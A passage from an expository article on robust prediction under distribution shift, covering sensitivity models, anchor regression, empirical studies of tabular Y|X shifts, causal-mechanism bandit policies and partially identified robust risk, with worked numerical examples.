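Sets of this kind also help in estimating causal effects. In 1958 Fisher argued that a genetic factor might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. To estimate the effect of smoking, an analyst needs to know how many non-smokers would have developed cancer if they had smoked. The data include the non-smokers' ages and medical histories, but not this outcome. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, therefore keep the distribution of the observed characteristics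 fixed and let the distribution of the outcomes differ from that of smokers with the same characteristics by at most a chosen f-divergence.

The older approach assumes that the hidden factor multiplies or divides each person's odds of smoking by at most Gamma. If a small group has an extreme genetic tendency to smoke, the analyst has to choose a huge Gamma, and the resulting range for the effect of smoking is too wide to be useful. Limiting an average divergence instead avoids this problem, but an average divergence is harder to judge than a ratio. For example, Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied to Fisher in 1959 that the genetic factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and people can argue about whether such a factor is plausible.

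When the relationships are linear, a named change can lead directly to a training method. Anchor regression, which Yang and colleagues review, uses an anchor variable, an outside influence such as region or date that affects the other variables without being affected by them. It splits a model's squared error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, and minimises

remainder + gamma × part explained by the anchor

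With gamma = 1 this is ordinary least squares. For larger gamma it is the worst-case squared error over all changes that act through the anchor and have an average squared size at most gamma times that of the variation in the training data. So gamma = 4 covers changes up to twice as large as those in the training data.

Suppose one model has a remainder of 0.80 and an explained part of 0.20, and another has 1.05 and 0.05. The first has the lower ordinary error, 1.00 against 1.10, but with gamma = 4 the second has the lower worst case, 1.25 against 1.60. Contamination bounds on error rates never reverse the order of two models. This method can, because it separates errors that vary with the region from errors that don't.

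A related method, DRIG, replaces the anchor with data from several environments, such as experiments that switch off different genes. Yang and colleagues extend the approach to data from a single environment by reweighting the cases according to the model's own predictions. Their method needs an assumption about how the causes produce the outcome, and they note that nobody can test the causal part of this assumption with data from only one distribution.

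### Which changes happen

A named set is useful only if real changes fall inside it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied real changes in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using 86,000 combinations of models and settings on five tabular datasets, where each row records facts about one case. They separated changes in the inputs from changes in the outcome given the inputs. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test populations, and they attributed 80% of these drops mainly to changes in the outcome given the inputs.

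Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, found the same pattern in 7,650 pairs of places from three datasets. In image data, changes in the inputs were more common. They attribute the difference to missing variables. A photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise what it shows, while a table of personal facts leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Two people with the same education, age and occupation may earn different amounts in different states because of local conditions the table doesn't record.

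These results count against marginal shift sets for tabular data, since such sets hold fixed the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, which changed most. They are also awkward for methods that require specifying a mechanism, such as that of Thams and colleagues, which needs the relevant variables to be in the data. A ball around the joint distribution at least allows the outcome to change for given inputs, whatever the reason.

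The attribution is difficult when two populations barely overlap. If the old data contain no one with an income above a certain level, there is no old rule for such people to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of change in the outcome given the inputs is ill-defined in this situation and proposes a replacement that an analyst can estimate from samples.

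Changes in the outcome given the inputs are also hard to notice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a detector that watched the inputs for signs of change, with models pretrained to make predictions on any new table. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the outcome classes and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed, but the detector did no better than when nothing had changed. When they altered the proportions of the classes, the detector often raised an alarm although accuracy barely moved. The swap is extreme, but any detector that sees only the inputs would have the same problem with a milder change of this kind.

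Naming the type of change hasn't yet led to reliably better models. In a later version of the study of five datasets, with 60,000 configurations, methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied a lot with the type of shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) similarly reports that several leading methods failed to improve mortality predictions for hospitals outside the training data. The paper attributes this to the gap between real medical changes and the specific ones the methods assume.

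### What the data cannot supply

An analyst who specifies what changes needs to know which variables cause which. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, call this their strongest assumption. They study policies that choose one of several actions for each person, such as a way of encouraging someone to vote. The user supplies a causal graph, and each uncertain variable depends on its causes through an equation whose coefficients can take any value within given limits.

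The data can help with two of the steps. To see whether a mechanism has changed between two cities, the analyst pools their data and tests whether the city helps predict a variable once that variable's causes are known. If it doesn't, the analyst can leave that mechanism fixed. To set the limits, the analyst fits the equations separately in each city and takes the smallest and largest value of each coefficient. A range of coefficients observed across cities is easier to defend than a divergence radius, although it covers only the variation seen in those cities.

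Avery and colleagues compared their method with methods based on Kullback-Leibler balls, using simulated data and an experiment on voter turnout in Michigan. Their method's estimates of how badly a policy could do were closer to the truth in every comparison. For the Michigan data, however, the "truth" was the worst result among the held-out cities, so the comparison favors methods that are not too cautious and cannot show what would happen in a worse city. For choosing a policy instead of evaluating one, their method did no better than the ball-based methods on the Michigan data and slightly worse at some sample sizes. Errors in the causal graph made its estimates more variable, but the ball-based methods failed to find a solution on some simulated data.

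Another drawback is that analysts get no protection against changes outside their list. In the laboratory testing example, suppose a new instrument lowers every result by two standard deviations while doctors order tests exactly as before. The model's accuracy is then 60%, below the "worst case" of 69%. A contamination neighbourhood would not help much either, because an offset in every result lies outside it. But an analyst who has listed the test result as a variable can at least ask whether its mechanism might change.

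Even when the analyst names the right kind of change, the training data may not determine the risk. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse this problem for linear models. Suppose an outcome Y is positively correlated with an input X, and X has never shifted in the training data. X may cause Y, or a hidden factor may cause both. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but if something outside the system pushes X upwards, Y will rise if X causes it and stay the same if a hidden factor causes both.

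Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case twice, over the future changes and over all the explanations that fit the training data. Let C be the largest effect that X could have on Y, in either direction, let w be the weight that the model gives to X, and let s be the average squared size of the future shift in X. The shift then adds up to

s × (C + |w|)²

to the expected squared error. With s = 4 and C = 1, a model with w = 0.5 can lose 9, while a model that ignores X can lose 4. If the shift is large enough, the best model gives no weight to X at all, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining. If it is small, some weight on X is worth the risk because X still helps to predict Y under the old conditions. The loss of 4 remains even for the best model, and it grows in proportion to s. More data from the same conditions would not reduce it, but data in which X has shifted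 would.

They tested the idea on measurements of gene activity. In each of 28 problems, the task was to predict the activity of one gene from three others, using data from normal cells and from cells in which biologists had switched off one of the three. Anchor regression and DRIG performed best when the test data contained only the kind of change seen in training. As the share of test cases with a different gene switched off grew, they fell further behind the method that allowed for unseen directions. However, that method needs C, which cannot be obtained from the training data.

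### When to leave the change open

For the fifty weighings, Huber's clipped estimator already limits the influence of bad readings, whatever their causes. Modelling copying errors, mislabelled samples and momentary faults separately would need data on errors that are rare by assumption.

The case for an open set is weaker in prediction, but it holds in some conditions. Avery and colleagues suggest that a Kullback-Leibler ball may be a good model when the uncertainty consists of small perturbations around the training data. Leaving the change open also makes sense when important variables are missing, as they often seem to be in tabular data about people, or when nobody can say which mechanisms are stable. The bound will be loose, but it does not depend on a causal graph that may be wrong.

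An analyst can also name the changes that seem likely and leave the distribution of a small share of cases unspecified. The worst-case formula for contamination still applies, with the worst average loss under the named changes replacing the average loss under P.

In the testing example, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 69% under the specified change in doctors' ordering. If the instrument may also read up to one standard deviation too high or too low, the guarantee falls to 65%. If a further 5% of patients may be of any kind, it falls to 62%. The hospital can check the instrument against reference samples and compare testing rates with its own records, so only the 5% is left to judgement.
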